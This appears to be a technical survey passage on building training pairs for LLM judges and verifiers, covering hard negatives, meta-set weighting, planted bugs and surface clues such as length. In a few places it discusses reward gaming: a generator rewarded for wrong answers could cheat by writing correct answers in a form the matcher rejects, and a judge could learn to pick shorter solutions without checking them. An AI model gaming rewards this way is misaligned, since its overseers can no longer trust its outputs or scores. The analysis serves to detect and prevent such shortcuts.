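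Average acceptance rates can also hide large differences between wrong solutions. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026), a mathematical study of repeated checking, gives each wrong solution its own probability of acceptance. A model may catch random errors very well and still accept certain errors nearly every time, especially those that the generator it checks tends to make. The paper therefore recommends measuring acceptance on the generator's own errors.

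Which wrong solutions are accepted also depends on the judge. In *JURIST*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had untrained judges compare the same programs eight times. On easy problems, a 1.7-billion-parameter judge gave the same verdict all eight times for 38% of the training examples, and an 8-billion-parameter judge did so for 70%. Hard negatives will gradually become easy as the judge improves.

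### Selecting by answers, tests and shared steps

The simplest method is to pick the most frequent wrong answer. Suppose that, of 20 attempts at the problem about Nora's pens, eleven give the correct answer, 22, five give 31, and the other four each give a different wrong answer. The rejected solution is then one of the five that end in 31. Five attempts rarely reach the same wrong number by accident, so 31 probably comes from a mistake that models are prone to, and a judge that solves the problem itself may make it too.

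This method also tends to select correct solutions that have been mislabeled as wrong. If someone had stored 31 as the reference answer, the most frequent "wrong" answer would be 22, the correct one. The same happens when a matcher cannot parse the usual form of the correct answer. A problem should be rechecked if its most frequent wrong answer is more common than its reference answer.

For code, the corresponding method is to pick the failing program with the highest pass rate. `warmest`, which fails only when every temperature is below zero, would be a good candidate. But Li and colleagues found that a program with a high pass rate may still have a fundamental problem. A correct program can also fail a test because the test is wrong. Requiring the pair's chosen program to pass every test gives some protection against this, because then at least one program has passed the test that the rejected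 one failed.

Another method is to look for a correct and a wrong solution that share their first steps. He, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Process Verification for Large Language Models via Tree-Based Preference Learning*, generate such pairs by having a model write several possible next steps from the same starting point. They estimate a step's quality as the share of completions from it that reach the reference answer, as in the automatic step labeling described earlier.

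Suppose that after "the packs hold 40 pens", the step "3 × 6 = 18" leads to the right answer in all eight completions, while "3 + 6 = 9" does so in one of eight. Their success rates differ by 0.875. The team required a difference of at least 0.375, then paired a correct completion of the better step with an incorrect completion of the worse one. This produced roughly 100,000 pairs from about 6,000 GSM8K problems.

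A score-only verifier trained on the pairs chose among 64 Mistral-7B solutions to each GSM8K test problem. Its choice was correct for 82.8% of the problems, compared with 70.7% for a verifier trained on single solutions labeled correct or incorrect. Shared steps alone probably don't explain the gain. An earlier method, Self-Explore, also builds pairs that share the steps before an error, and a verifier trained on its pairs reached only 72.2%.

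He and colleagues also varied the difference in quality required between paired solutions. Raising it produced better verifiers up to a point, which they attribute to less noise, but performance fell at 0.5. They suggest that a requirement this high removes too many comparisons between similar solutions. Close pairs therefore seem useful as long as the quality estimates are accurate enough to show which solution is better.

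When a judge reads both solutions, shared steps reduce the differences in style and length that could reveal the label. But they also leave the judge fewer lines to check, because the error cannot come before the first line that differs. Two nearly identical solutions may therefore be easier to compare than two that use different methods, even if the wrong one would be hard to catch by itself.

### Selecting with a scoring program

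Lu and colleagues select wrong solutions with MathVerifier, a program that compares each solution with a reference solution. It uses small language models and an algebra program to give each solution six error scores from 0 to 1. Wrongness is the weighted sum of these scores, with weights of 0.25 for the final answer, 0.20 for logical consistency, 0.10 for the order of steps, and 0.15 each for meaning, missing or extra steps, and symbolic errors. In the notebook example, the wrong solution has error scores of 1.0 for its final answer and 0.41 for logic, and its wrongness is about 0.37.

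The team started with about 600,000 solutions and removed broken outputs, flawless correct solutions and completely misguided ones, which left about 280,000. It then looked for wrong solutions with a wrongness between 0.3 and 0.7 and at least one raised score for structure or logic. This produced only about 10,000 pairs.

The team used DPO to train three versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter solver on the pairs. For comparison, they also trained each version on random pairs of correct and incorrect solutions. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved.

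| Solver before DPO | MATH: before | MATH: random pairs | MATH: hard pairs | GSM8K: before | GSM8K: random pairs | GSM8K: hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 55.3 | 54.5 | 57.2 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 74.2 |
| The same model after math fine-tuning | 65.2 | 64.1 | 67.1 | 76.3 | 77.1 | 80.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 76.2 | 75.3 | 77.7 | 83.4 | 84.0 | 86.2 |

The hard pairs did better every time, by 1.6 to 3.0 points. However, MathVerifier also influenced which correct solutions entered the pairs and gave some pairs more weight in training. Either of these changes could have contributed to the gain, as could the harder wrong solutions.

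The selection rule may also miss the hardest errors. If MathVerifier finds nothing wrong except the final answer, wrongness is only 0.25, below the minimum of 0.3. This excludes many correct solutions that a matcher has wrongly rejected, but also wrong solutions that otherwise look fine.

### Training a model to write plausible errors

Instead of searching for convincing wrong solutions, one can train a model to write them. Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, call their method Plausible Negative Samples (PNS). They first trained a small reward model on correct and incorrect solutions. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO, using a reward that favors wrong answers:

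| Output | Reward |
|---|---|
| Valid format, wrong answer | 1 + λᵣ × reward model's score + λ꜀ × reasoning score |
| Valid format, right answer | λ꜀ × reasoning score |
| Invalid format | −1 |

The constants λᵣ and λ꜀ weight the two scores. The reward model's score is rounded to one of 11 levels and rescaled to run from 0 to 1, which makes small differences harder to exploit. Another language model produces the reasoning score by grading relevance, consistency, instruction following and text quality from 0 to 3 each, and the total is divided by 12. The format check requires a boxed answer and real mathematical work. Without it, the model could earn the reward for a wrong answer by leaving the box empty.

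PNS trains solvers rather than judges. Di and colleagues used DPO to further train models that had already gone through reinforcement learning, with the models' own correct solutions as the chosen ones. The table shows average accuracy on seven benchmarks for different sources of rejected solutions.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 39.43 | 32.14 | 24.53 |
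| Plus DPO, ordinary sampled errors | 38.86 | 28.28 | 24.01 |
| Plus DPO, errors from a model trained with a language model's grades | 38.69 | 31.98 | 22.46 |
| Plus DPO, PNS errors | 39.89 | 32.69 | 24.77 |

PNS gained only 0.24 to 0.55 points over reinforcement learning alone. The abstract's figure of 2.03% matches the 7B model's lead over a different baseline, a model fine-tuned to imitate wrong solutions. PNS led training on ordinary sampled errors by 0.8 to 4.4 points, mostly because those errors made the models worse.

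Another experiment tested plausibility more cleanly by applying PNS directly to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with and without the reward model's score. Average accuracy on five math benchmarks was 33.3% before training, 34.5% with full PNS and 32.3% without the score. The difference is small, and two of the benchmarks have only 30 problems each, but it suggests that convincing wrong solutions were more useful than solutions that were merely wrong.

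The PNS errors also differed in kind. A language model classified most of them as wrong facts, theorems or definitions inside coherent reasoning, while ordinary errors were mainly logical. The reward model scored PNS solutions almost as highly as correct ones, but this is weak evidence that they are plausible. PNS trained its generator to score well with this same reward model, which picked the correct solution in only 81.4% of pairs on a MATH test, so a better judge might not rate the solutions as highly.

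Using PNS for judges would raise two further problems. All rejected solutions would come from one specially trained model, so a judge could learn to recognize its style. And a generator rewarded for wrong answers with sound reasoning could easily cheat by solving the problem correctly and writing the answer in a form that the matcher rejects. The format check prevents crude versions of this, but probably not all.

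### JURIST: training on weaker generators and judging stronger ones

A team usually has many labeled solutions from older, weaker models and few from the models its judge will evaluate. Qin and colleagues studied this mismatch with JURIST, a 1.7-billion-parameter judge that compares programs two at a time and selects the one with the most wins. The problems come from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark that keeps adding contest problems and records their release dates.

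| | Training set | Meta set | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release dates | before August 2024 | August 2024 to January 2025 | February to April 2025 |
| Generators | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, Qwen3-Coder-30B | o4-mini, DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale | DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale |
| Hard problems | 23.0% | 27.9% | 46.6% |
| Hard problems from AtCoder | 9.3% | 21.3% | 34.4% |

The meta set is small but closer to the test set in every row. JURIST does not learn from it directly. Instead, the meta set determines how much each part of the older training set should count. Training alternates between two steps:

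1. Update the judge on the training set, multiplying each example's loss by its weight.
2. Calculate how a slightly larger weight for each example would have changed the updated judge's loss on the meta set. Raise the weights that would have reduced this loss and lower those that would have increased it.

The change in an example's weight is proportional to a product:

change in weight ∝ √(p(1 − p)) × alignment

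p is the probability that the judge gives the right verdict. The square root is the learning signal under GRPO. It is 0.5 when the judge is right half the time, about 0.33 when it is right seven times out of eight, and 0 when it is always right. Alignment measures whether the update that helps with this example also helps with the meta set. If alignment is negative, the weight falls.

Qin and colleagues tried separate weights for every example, weights computed from each example's loss, and one weight for each of six domains (two contest platforms, each with three difficulty levels). The domain weights worked best with GRPO. The next table shows how often the selected program passed all tests. Results for the trained judges are averages over ten evaluation runs.

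| Method | All 131 problems | 61 hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 76.0% | 54.9% |
| Training set, equal weights | 83.4% | 69.0% |
| Meta set only | 82.1% | 66.7% |
| Both sets combined | 82.8% | 67.7% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on 442 pairs from the stronger generators | 82.1% | 65.9% |
| Training set, cut to match the meta set's mix of domains | 82.2% | 66.9% |
| Training set, learned domain weights | 84.7% | 71.6% |
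| Perfect selection | 87.0% | 75.4% |

Training on the meta set alone gave worse results than training on the older data, and adding it to the older data did not help. Using the meta set to choose the weights raised accuracy on hard problems by 2.6 points over equal weights and by 3.9 points over combining the sets. The meta set's small size is a likely reason. A judge trained on a few hundred pairs sees each one many times and may memorize them, while fitting only six weights allows much less memorization.

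The differences are small. On the test set, all four candidate programs passed for 63.4% of problems and none passed for 13%, so the choice of program mattered for only about 31 problems. A gain of 2.6 points on 61 hard problems is fewer than two problems. The gain over equal weights was statistically significant across the ten runs, but these runs repeated only the judging, so a second training run might change the order. The best support for learned weights comes from a separate 14-billion-parameter judge trained with DPO and two related methods, where they raised average accuracy on hard problems from 66.1% to between 68.3% and 68.9%.

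In the paper's best-known result, JURIST matched Claude Sonnet 4.6 on hard problems, at 73.8%, for $0.23 instead of $106.48. The 73.8% comes from a single evaluation pass, and the ten-run average was 71.6%. Across candidates from four generators, JURIST selected a passing program for 58.0% of problems on average, compared with 55.6% for DeepSeek GRM, a judge about nine times larger, and 53.0% for random selection.

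#### Stronger candidates or harder problems?

The meta set has stronger candidates, later problems and more hard problems, so the main comparison cannot show which of these mattered. The domain weights can vary by platform or difficulty level but not by generator, and all the programs in the training set came from the weaker models. The gain must therefore have come from changing the mix of problems during training. The stronger candidates could have helped only by influencing which problems received more weight.

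Weighting individual examples could have favored programs that resembled those of the stronger models. Over five evaluation runs, the two versions of this method reached 69.5% and 69.8% on hard problems, compared with 71.5% for domain weights and 68.5% for equal weights. These results give little reason to think that the improvement came from choosing particular candidates.

Difficulty clearly affected the weights. Midway through training, the update would have raised the weight of 62% of medium examples and 60% of hard ones, but only 45% of easy ones. Hard examples also had about 1.26 times the alignment of easy ones, and this ratio barely changed when the team used only the easy part of the meta set. Training on hard problems therefore seems to help the judge with easier ones too.

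The generator had a modest separate effect. Qin and colleagues also collected DeepSeek programs for the training problems so that they could compare generators on the same problems. Updates from one generator's programs aligned better with meta-set examples from the same generator than with examples from other generators. The excess was 0.025 on a scale where 1 means identical directions, with a 95% interval from 0.010 to 0.040. For examples from the same contest platform, the excess was 0.019, and the interval included zero. The generator result is evidence that errors differ between generators in ways that matter to a judge, but it doesn't show how much a better match would improve accuracy.

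A direct test would use two more meta sets, one with strong candidates for old problems and one with weak candidates for new problems. The closest experiment in the paper replaced the meta set with tasks from BigCodeBench, another programming benchmark. Average accuracy fell only from 58.0% to 57.4%, and accuracy on hard problems stayed at 38.9%, so the problems don't need to match closely. But the replacement also consisted of relatively hard tasks with strong candidates, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

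### The costs of hard negatives

Hard negatives are rare because strong generators make few mistakes, and a judge catches many of those. Lu and colleagues discarded about 98% of their solutions. When a problem is too easy to yield wrong answers, some teams create them through edits such as changing a sign or an operator, as in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026).

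An error can also be too subtle for the judge to learn from. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, the accuracy of models that checked solutions to hard math problems leveled off at around 65%, even among models that were better at solving problems. A judge that cannot detect an error may still be right about half the time by guessing, and according to the formula above, the learning signal is largest at that accuracy. The pairs that a judge gets right half the time will therefore include some with errors it is starting to detect, some with errors it cannot detect, and some in which both solutions are correct.

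In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three leading models wrote solutions to very difficult problems and then checked their own steps. On most problems, they judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. A model that approved every step would score the same on both measures, so on those problems the models rejected more incorrect steps than correct ones. Judges may therefore be able to learn from some errors made by models as strong as they are.

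Wrong labels are a more serious cost. The methods that find convincing errors also find correct solutions that a checker has rejected, because nothing is more convincing than a correct solution. Let m be the share of solutions labeled incorrect that are actually correct. If a judge accepts a correct solution with probability t and a wrong one with probability e, and the team keeps only accepted solutions, then

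share of kept solutions that are actually correct = mt / [mt + (1 − m)e]

The table assumes t = 90%. If the matcher wrongly rejects 5% of correct solutions, m is about 5% when the generator is right half the time and 31% when it is right 90% of the time.

| Share mislabeled before selection (m) | Judge accepts 50% of wrong solutions | Judge accepts 20% | Judge accepts 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 4% | 15% |
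| 5% | 9% | 19% | 49% |
| 31% | 45% | 67% | 89% |

A better judge accepts fewer wrong solutions, so a larger share of the "hard negatives" it selects are correct solutions mislabeled as wrong. A second check of the labels is therefore worthwhile, and it takes relatively little work because only the selected solutions need it.

### Hard negatives against random ones

Few experiments directly test whether training on hard wrong solutions produces better judges than training on random ones. A clean test would keep the problems, the correct solutions and the number of pairs the same, recheck all labels, and change only the wrong solutions. None of the experiments discussed here does this for a judge that reasons in text and is trained with reinforcement learning.

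*AceMath* (2024) ran a related test, but with easy negatives. For each problem, 14 models wrote four solutions each, and an existing reward model ranked them. To avoid correct solutions mislabeled as incorrect, the team sampled negatives from the 14 lowest-ranked incorrect solutions. It took positives from the 14 highest-ranked correct ones. A score-only reward model trained on these data averaged 67.41% accuracy when choosing one of eight solutions, compared with 67.07% when the training solutions were sampled at random.

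This gain of 0.34 points is too small to show that easy negatives are better, and the filter changed both the preferred and the rejected solutions. It also left the negatives unchanged on problems with 14 or fewer incorrect solutions, which are the easier problems, where label errors are most concentrated. Still, removing the most convincing negatives did not noticeably harm the reward model when labels were noisy.

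A chemistry study raises the same concern about labels. *FREA* (2026) trained models to recognize feasible reactions, using five methods of generating infeasible ones. Only the method with the least reliable negatives changed average performance by a statistically significant amount, lowering it by 6.4 points on a 100-point ranking measure. Experts considered 77.2% of that method's negatives truly infeasible, compared with about 93% for three of the others. The methods also differed in other ways, so label quality may not explain the whole drop. Effects also varied by test, with one method raising performance by 12.1 points on one source of reactions and lowering it by 2.8 points on another.

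The best evidence for judges that reason in text is the comparison by Singh and colleagues. It favored training on stronger generators' solutions but did not separate the effect of stronger generators from that of harder problems. Experiments by Lu and colleagues and by Di and colleagues favor hard negatives more clearly, but they trained solvers, which learn to avoid writing errors. Their results may not carry over to judges, which have to find errors in someone else's work.

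## Making wrong solutions by editing correct ones

A team can put one error into a correct solution instead of searching a generator's failures for convincing mistakes. The two solutions then have the same author and nearly the same length, and they differ only in the error. The edited solution is almost correct, and the team knows exactly where the error is.

Editing also works on problems that a generator almost never gets wrong. Sampling produces very few pairs for these problems, but editing can turn nearly every sample into a pair. However, a judge that learns to spot planted errors may not spot the errors that models make by themselves.

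### One edit in math and one in code

The correct solution to the problem about Nora's pens has three steps: 5 × 8 = 40, 3 × 6 = 18 and 40 − 18 = 22. Here are four edits to the second step:

| Edit to "3 × 6 = 18" | Next line | Answer | Checker's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change 18 to 16, keep the rest | 40 − 18 = 22 | 22 | Correct |
| Change 18 to 16, recompute the rest | 40 − 16 = 24 | 24 | Incorrect |
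| Swap 3 and 6 | 40 − 18 = 22 | 22 | Correct |
| Change × to +, recompute the rest | 40 − 9 = 31 | 31 | Incorrect |

The first edit makes one line false but doesn't change the final answer, and the swap creates no error. The last edit reproduces Solution B, which contains a mistake a weak generator might well make. Even when the later steps are recomputed from an error, the final answer can still be correct. If the question were whether Nora has more than 20 pens left, 24 would give the same "yes" as 22.

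The same thing happens with code. This is a correct version of `warmest`, which finds the highest temperature in a list:

```python
def warmest(temps):
    best = temps[0]
    for t in temps:
        if t > best:
            best = t
    return best
```

Program mutation makes small mechanical changes to such code. Software testers use it to find out whether their tests would notice a bug.

| Mutation | Effect | Test results |
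|---|---|---|
| `>` becomes `>=` | Sometimes replaces the best value with an equal one | Passes all |
| `in temps` becomes `in temps[1:]` | Skips comparing the first temperature with itself | Passes all |
| `best = temps[0]` becomes `best = 0` | Returns 0 if every temperature is below zero | Fails only the frosty list |
| `>` becomes `<` | Returns the lowest temperature | Fails almost all |

The first two mutations are harmless. The third restores the original bug, which would also pass without the frosty list. The checker cannot tell a harmless mutation from a bug that the tests miss, so a team should discard both. In general, a safe procedure has four steps:

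1. Start with a solution that the checker accepts.
2. Change one step or line, and recompute whatever depends on it.
3. Run the checker again, and keep the pair only if the edited solution fails.
4. Confirm that it fails for the intended reason.

The fourth step matters because a program with a missing bracket fails every test, whatever bug the editor intended. The instructions in *WitnessGym* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, let the agent that plants a bug run the test command up to three times and forbid it to claim success if the failure is unrelated to the bug.

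Rechecking makes the labels of rejected solutions very reliable. Answer matchers mostly fail on unfamiliar formats, but the matcher has already accepted the original answer's format, and the edit changes only the value. With code, a failed test shows that the edited program behaves differently from the original, which passed. This proves an error unless the problem has several valid outputs and the tests accept only one. If the original has a bug that the tests miss, the edited copy normally has the same bug and a second one, so the original is still the better program and the preference label is still correct.

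### Simple rules and model-written bugs

The simplest edits change numbers. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) studied the mistakes two small models made in four-digit multiplication and wrote six rules to imitate those mistakes. One rule makes carrying errors. For example, in 9,872 + 86,380 = 96,252, the leftmost column adds up to 9, but the rule treats it as 10, which gives 106,252. Other rules replace one or two digits or add a random number between −100 and 100.

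For FARE, Xu and colleagues used rules to introduce errors into function calls, the short commands a language model writes to use a tool. If the correct call is `forecast(city="Oslo", days=3)`, a rule can change 3 to "three", add an argument that the function does not have, or delete the closing bracket. They used such edits to make preference pairs, as well as single calls for the judge to mark right or wrong.

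On When2Call, a test of tool use, the larger FARE judge picked the better response in both presentation orders for 76.7% of pairs, compared with 61.3% for gpt-oss-20B, the model it started from, and 75.8% for GPT-5. The edited calls were only part of the 2.5 million training examples, so they may not explain the gain. An ordinary program can catch a missing bracket or a wrong type, so these errors are less useful for training a judge than a valid call with the wrong city.

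Mutation also works on whole software projects. *Training Data for Coding Assistants* describes how the team behind SWE-smith, a bug collection for training coding agents, used a program that deletes loops or reorders lines. The team also had OpenAI's o3-mini write bugs, combined bugs into harder ones, and undid past changes to the projects. It kept only code that failed at least one test, and trained an agent mainly on the model-written bugs and the undone changes.

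A language model can write errors that are less mechanical than those a rule produces, but its instructions have to suit the judge being trained. In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) asked an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4 for bugs that required a debugger and that reading the code would not reveal. Such bugs may suit an agent that can run the program, but a judge that only reads two programs would often have to guess which is correct.

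Several judge models were trained on Code-Preference-Pairs, a dataset of programs with deliberate bugs. *RM-R1* (2025), which used 8,000 of its pairs, gives an early description of how it was built. A model is asked to add bugs to a program. The builders then swap the broken and corrected versions in some examples and remove comments about the errors. If they left the comments in, the buggy `warmest` might contain a line such as `best = 0  # wrong for negative values`, and a judge could identify the worse program just by reading the comment. *RightDiff* likewise explains that the cleanup is meant to stop a judge from inferring the preference from style.

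*RightDiff* and *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also include the dataset in their training mixes. Both credit it to a 2026 paper, but *RM-R1* used it in 2025, so its origin is unclear. The descriptions of the dataset mention edits but no tests. If nobody ran the programs, some pairs may contain two equivalent programs, such as `warmest` written with `>` and with `>=`. All three judges were also trained on other datasets, so their scores don't isolate the effect of the planted bugs.

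### Correct steps in the wrong place

A true step can still be wrong if it is in the wrong place. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) makes wrong steps by moving correct ones. Its method, PRISM, trains a model to score each step of a solution. PRISM starts with math solutions in which people have labeled every step, and pairs a correct next step with an incorrect one that follows the same beginning. This gave about 26,000 pairs.

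A technique called temporal lookahead then uses later steps of the same solution as wrong next steps. After "the packs hold 40 pens", the chosen next step is "3 × 6 = 18", and the rejected one is "she has 22 left". The rejected step is true, but nothing written so far supports it. With these additions, the training set grew to roughly 220,000 pairs without new human labels.

Training uses the Bradley-Terry formula on the scores of the two steps, beginning with the pairs that are easier to tell apart. The table shows results on PRMBench, a test of step-level checking:

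| Model | Wrong steps accepted | Correct steps rejected | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 69.3% | 4.3% | 65.5 |
| Trained on human-labeled pairs | 60.6% | 7.2% | 67.3 |
| Trained with moved steps, each scored separately | 67.0% | 6.0% | 65.6 |
| PRISM: trained with moved steps, in pairs | 47.1% | 12.7% | 68.0 |

Moved steps helped noticeably only when the model compared them in pairs. PRISM accepted far fewer wrong steps but rejected three times as many correct steps as the original model. It scored only 0.7 points higher overall than the model trained on human-labeled pairs alone.

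Temporal lookahead creates false labels when two steps can come in either order. Nora's solution could also begin with 3 × 6 = 18, but the method would label that a wrong first step. A checker cannot correct these labels, because a solution with reordered or skipped steps still ends in 22. The method may suit models that score steps, but it seems a poor source of pairs for judges that compare whole solutions.

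For about 30% of CodeScaler's training data, Zhu and colleagues added a pairing of a problem with an entire program written for a different one. Agrawal and colleagues consider unrelated negatives of this kind too easy, but Zhu and colleagues meant them to stop the reward model from giving high scores to good code that doesn't address the problem.

### Planted errors against natural ones

Agrawal and colleagues also object to edits that change the content of a step, because these can leave "superficial artifacts" that a model learns to exploit. One likely artifact is improbable text. An error that a model makes by itself was at least fairly likely under that model, but a randomly substituted digit often is not. Since the judge is also a language model, it might detect the unlikely digit without checking the arithmetic. Making harmless edits to some of the chosen solutions, such as swapping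 factors or renaming variables, could help because signs of editing would then point less clearly to the wrong solution. Several experiments have examined how well training on planted errors carries over to natural ones.

#### CriticGPT

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that writes code reviews. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and described each bug as a reviewer would. They also had to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. This rule made the bugs noticeably subtler, although the team did not enforce it strictly.

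Critics trained without the planted bugs did much worse on both planted and natural bugs. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the quality of the ratings was the reason. Contractors agreed more often about which review was better when they knew which bug it should mention. This is evidence that knowing where the error is helps, but it does not show that planted bugs are better training material than natural ones. Much of that advantage also disappears when a checker supplies the labels, because nobody has to rate the reviews.

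CriticGPT's skill at reviewing planted bugs carried over only partly to natural ones. On natural bugs, contractors preferred its reviews to human ones 63% of the time. But its advantage over ChatGPT was larger on planted bugs, and it learned to leave out types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. The comparison is imperfect because the natural bugs were ones a person had already caught, which made them easier and less severe.

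In a smaller experiment closer to a judge's task, the team sampled one passing and one failing program for hard contest problems and gave contractors 20 minutes to pick the correct one. Reviews by an early critic did not significantly help them. The problems were hard enough to require many samples, so this result may reflect their difficulty more than the effect of planted bugs.

#### Models that correct themselves

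Wu and colleagues compared the two kinds of error most directly. They trained three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on multiplication and small sudoku puzzles. One in five training solutions contained one to four planted errors, each followed by a note flagging the mistake and then the correct step. They then cut off new solutions right after the first error and recorded whether the model flagged the error.

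| Model and task | Planted errors noticed | Natural errors noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, sudoku | 94% | 8% |

The rules could usually produce the natural mistakes. For each of 100 natural errors in multiplication, Wu and colleagues generated 10,000 planted ones at the same step. The exact natural error appeared among them at least 95% of the time for every model. They conclude that natural errors depend on their context, so generating the same wrong numbers is not enough.

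Part of the drop may have a simpler cause. The natural errors came from a copy of the same model, trained on the same tasks without planted errors. A model that checks a step by redoing it is likely to repeat its own mistake, and the models often did so even after they had flagged an error. A judge that reads another model's work would have this problem less often. The models in the study were also very small, and they were trained on examples instead of with reinforcement learning. Still, a judge could probably do well on planted errors and miss many natural ones.

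#### Bugs made by accident

Sonwane and colleagues tried to produce natural bugs on demand by asking an agent to add a feature to a software project without breaking anything. They saved the result whenever an existing test failed. They then compared these accidental bugs with deliberate ones as training material for a 32-billion-parameter agent that fixes bugs. Each set of added training data had the same number of examples, about 1,200, in which Claude Sonnet 4 fixed a bug. They tested the trained agents on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems.

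| Added training examples | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 49.9% |
| Bugs an agent planted on request | 49.9% |
| SWE-smith's synthetic bugs | 50.5% |
| Bugs from undoing human changes | 50.7% |
| Accidental bugs | 51.9% |

The two-point lead over bugs planted on request amounts to about ten problems. With a 14-billion-parameter agent, adding the accidental bugs by the same training method lowered the result from 41.1% to 40.4%. The accidental bugs were also harder, since Claude Sonnet 4 fixed 41.4% of them and 54.6% of the planted ones. They changed about four files on average, compared with one for the planted bugs. So their difficulty could explain the gain as well as their naturalness could.

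Accidental bugs, like sampled errors, get rarer as models improve. Sonwane and colleagues note that a strong agent may eventually stop breaking tests when it adds features. They suggest letting the weaker model being trained produce the bugs instead.

#### Choosing between the two for a judge

Planted errors may be good enough for ranking models even when they are unrealistic. *DataTrace* (2026) tested three models on finding the cause of faults in data pipelines, using 258 planted faults and ten real incidents. The models ranked in the same order on both sets, even though the sets had no fault type in common and almost all the real faults were logical mistakes that caused no error message. The best model found the cause of 43% of the planted faults and 70% of the real ones, and the weakest found about 10% of each. With only three models, the matching order could easily be a coincidence.

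All this evidence is indirect for training a judge, because the models in these experiments wrote reviews, corrected themselves or fixed bugs. It favors using sampled errors as the main source, and edits for problems that generators no longer get wrong. When the generator still fails sometimes, pairs that share their first steps, like those of He and colleagues, are a compromise because their errors are natural. A team that trains on planted errors should measure its judge on sampled ones, since Wu and colleagues found that scores on the two can be far apart.

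## Surface clues that reveal the label, and how to remove them

A surface clue is a feature, such as length or formatting, that predicts the label without any check of the content. Edits can leave clues that reveal the wrong solution, but ordinary sampled pairs contain them too. If the shorter solution is correct in 75% of a team's pairs, a judge that always picks the shorter one gets an average reward of 0.75 without checking either solution.

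Training leads a judge that checks nothing toward this rule. If it names the shorter solution with probability s, then

average reward = 0.75s + 0.25(1 − s) = 0.25 + 0.5s

The reward keeps rising until s = 1. At that point all judgments of a pair agree, so GRPO provides no signal, even on the quarter of pairs that the judge gets wrong, and the judge can get stuck.

Surface clues also help a judge that checks the solutions. Suppose a judge finds the error in 60% of pairs and guesses on the rest, for an accuracy of 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. If the shorter solution is correct in 75% of the remaining pairs and the judge picks it whenever it is unsure, its accuracy rises to 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.9. Unless the team also grades the judge's stated reasons, it can't distinguish this gain from one due to better checking.

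Models also judge surface features more reliably than correctness. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had 21 language models compare 50,013 response pairs on 87 attributes and name the better response in each pair. It asked about each attribute with the responses in both orders and counted only answers that stayed the same. When two models disagreed about which response was better, they still agreed 92.5% of the time on which was more verbose, but only 66.0% of the time on which had the more correct final answer.

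### Clues in sampled pairs

| Clue | Why it predicts the label |
|---|---|
| Length | Generators tend to write more when they go wrong |
| Cut-off ending | The checker marks unfinished solutions incorrect |
| No final answer | The answer matcher finds nothing to compare |
| Hedging, such as "perhaps" | Generators may hedge more when they are wrong |
| Formatting | Matchers reject some answer formats, and generators have different habits |
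| Code that does not parse | It fails every test |
| Style of a weaker generator | Weaker generators write more of the incorrect solutions |

The formula for generator habits, ½ + ½ × |a − b|, also applies to these clues. If 10% of incorrect solutions stop mid-sentence and no correct ones do, a judge that looks only for cut-off endings is right 55% of the time. A judge that combines several weak clues like this one can be right more often.

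#### Length

*ShorterBetter* (2025) had two small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 attempt each of 150 math problems ten times, and kept the problems that had both correct and incorrect attempts. Incorrect attempts averaged 5,541 more tokens (word pieces) than correct ones for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 5,910 more for the 7-billion-parameter one. This gap appears even when the problem and the generator are the same, so taking both solutions from one generator does not remove the length clue. But the counts include the models' long drafts, so the gap between the final solutions is probably much smaller.

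In *U-Space* (2026), the median incorrect attempt was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median correct one on four benchmarks. The two length distributions still overlapped heavily, so length is weak evidence of whether any single solution is correct.

*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) used length alone to separate correct from incorrect answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. For eight models, this method ranked a random correct answer above a random incorrect one 84% to 93% of the time. The rate was highest for Gemma-3-27B, which had no special training in reasoning, so the clue is not limited to models that write long drafts. Part of the effect may come from difficulty, because hard problems produce both longer answers and more errors. Difficulty has no such effect within a preference pair, because both solutions answer the same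 problem.

Length carries information about correctness, but the relationship changes from one kind of task to another, which weakens the case for letting a judge use it. In the same study, the ranking figures for length fell by 8 to 22 percentage points outside the original domain, more than for any other signal tested.

The relationship between verbosity and the preferred label can even reverse from one dataset to another. Cao and colleagues found that the more verbose response was labeled better 79% of the time in Nectar, a set of chat preferences labeled by AI, but only 27% of the time in PPE Best-of-K, a benchmark whose labels depend on correctness in math, code, science and similar tasks. The more concise response was labeled better 34% of the time in Nectar and 78% in PPE. A judge that learned from PPE-like pairs to prefer concise answers would usually be wrong on Nectar. These percentages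 are based on models' impressions of verbosity rather than word counts, and cover only pairs where the impression stayed the same when the two responses were swapped.

PPE is also a common test for judges, and the length clue could inflate scores on it. Across all 17 datasets in the study, the models could decide which response was more verbose in about 65% of pairs. If the share is similar in PPE, choosing the less verbose response in those pairs and guessing in the others would be right about 65% of the time (0.65 × 73% + 0.35 × 50%). Whitehouse and colleagues report 65.7% for Llama-3.3-70B, the base model for their largest judge.

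#### Hedging and stray markers

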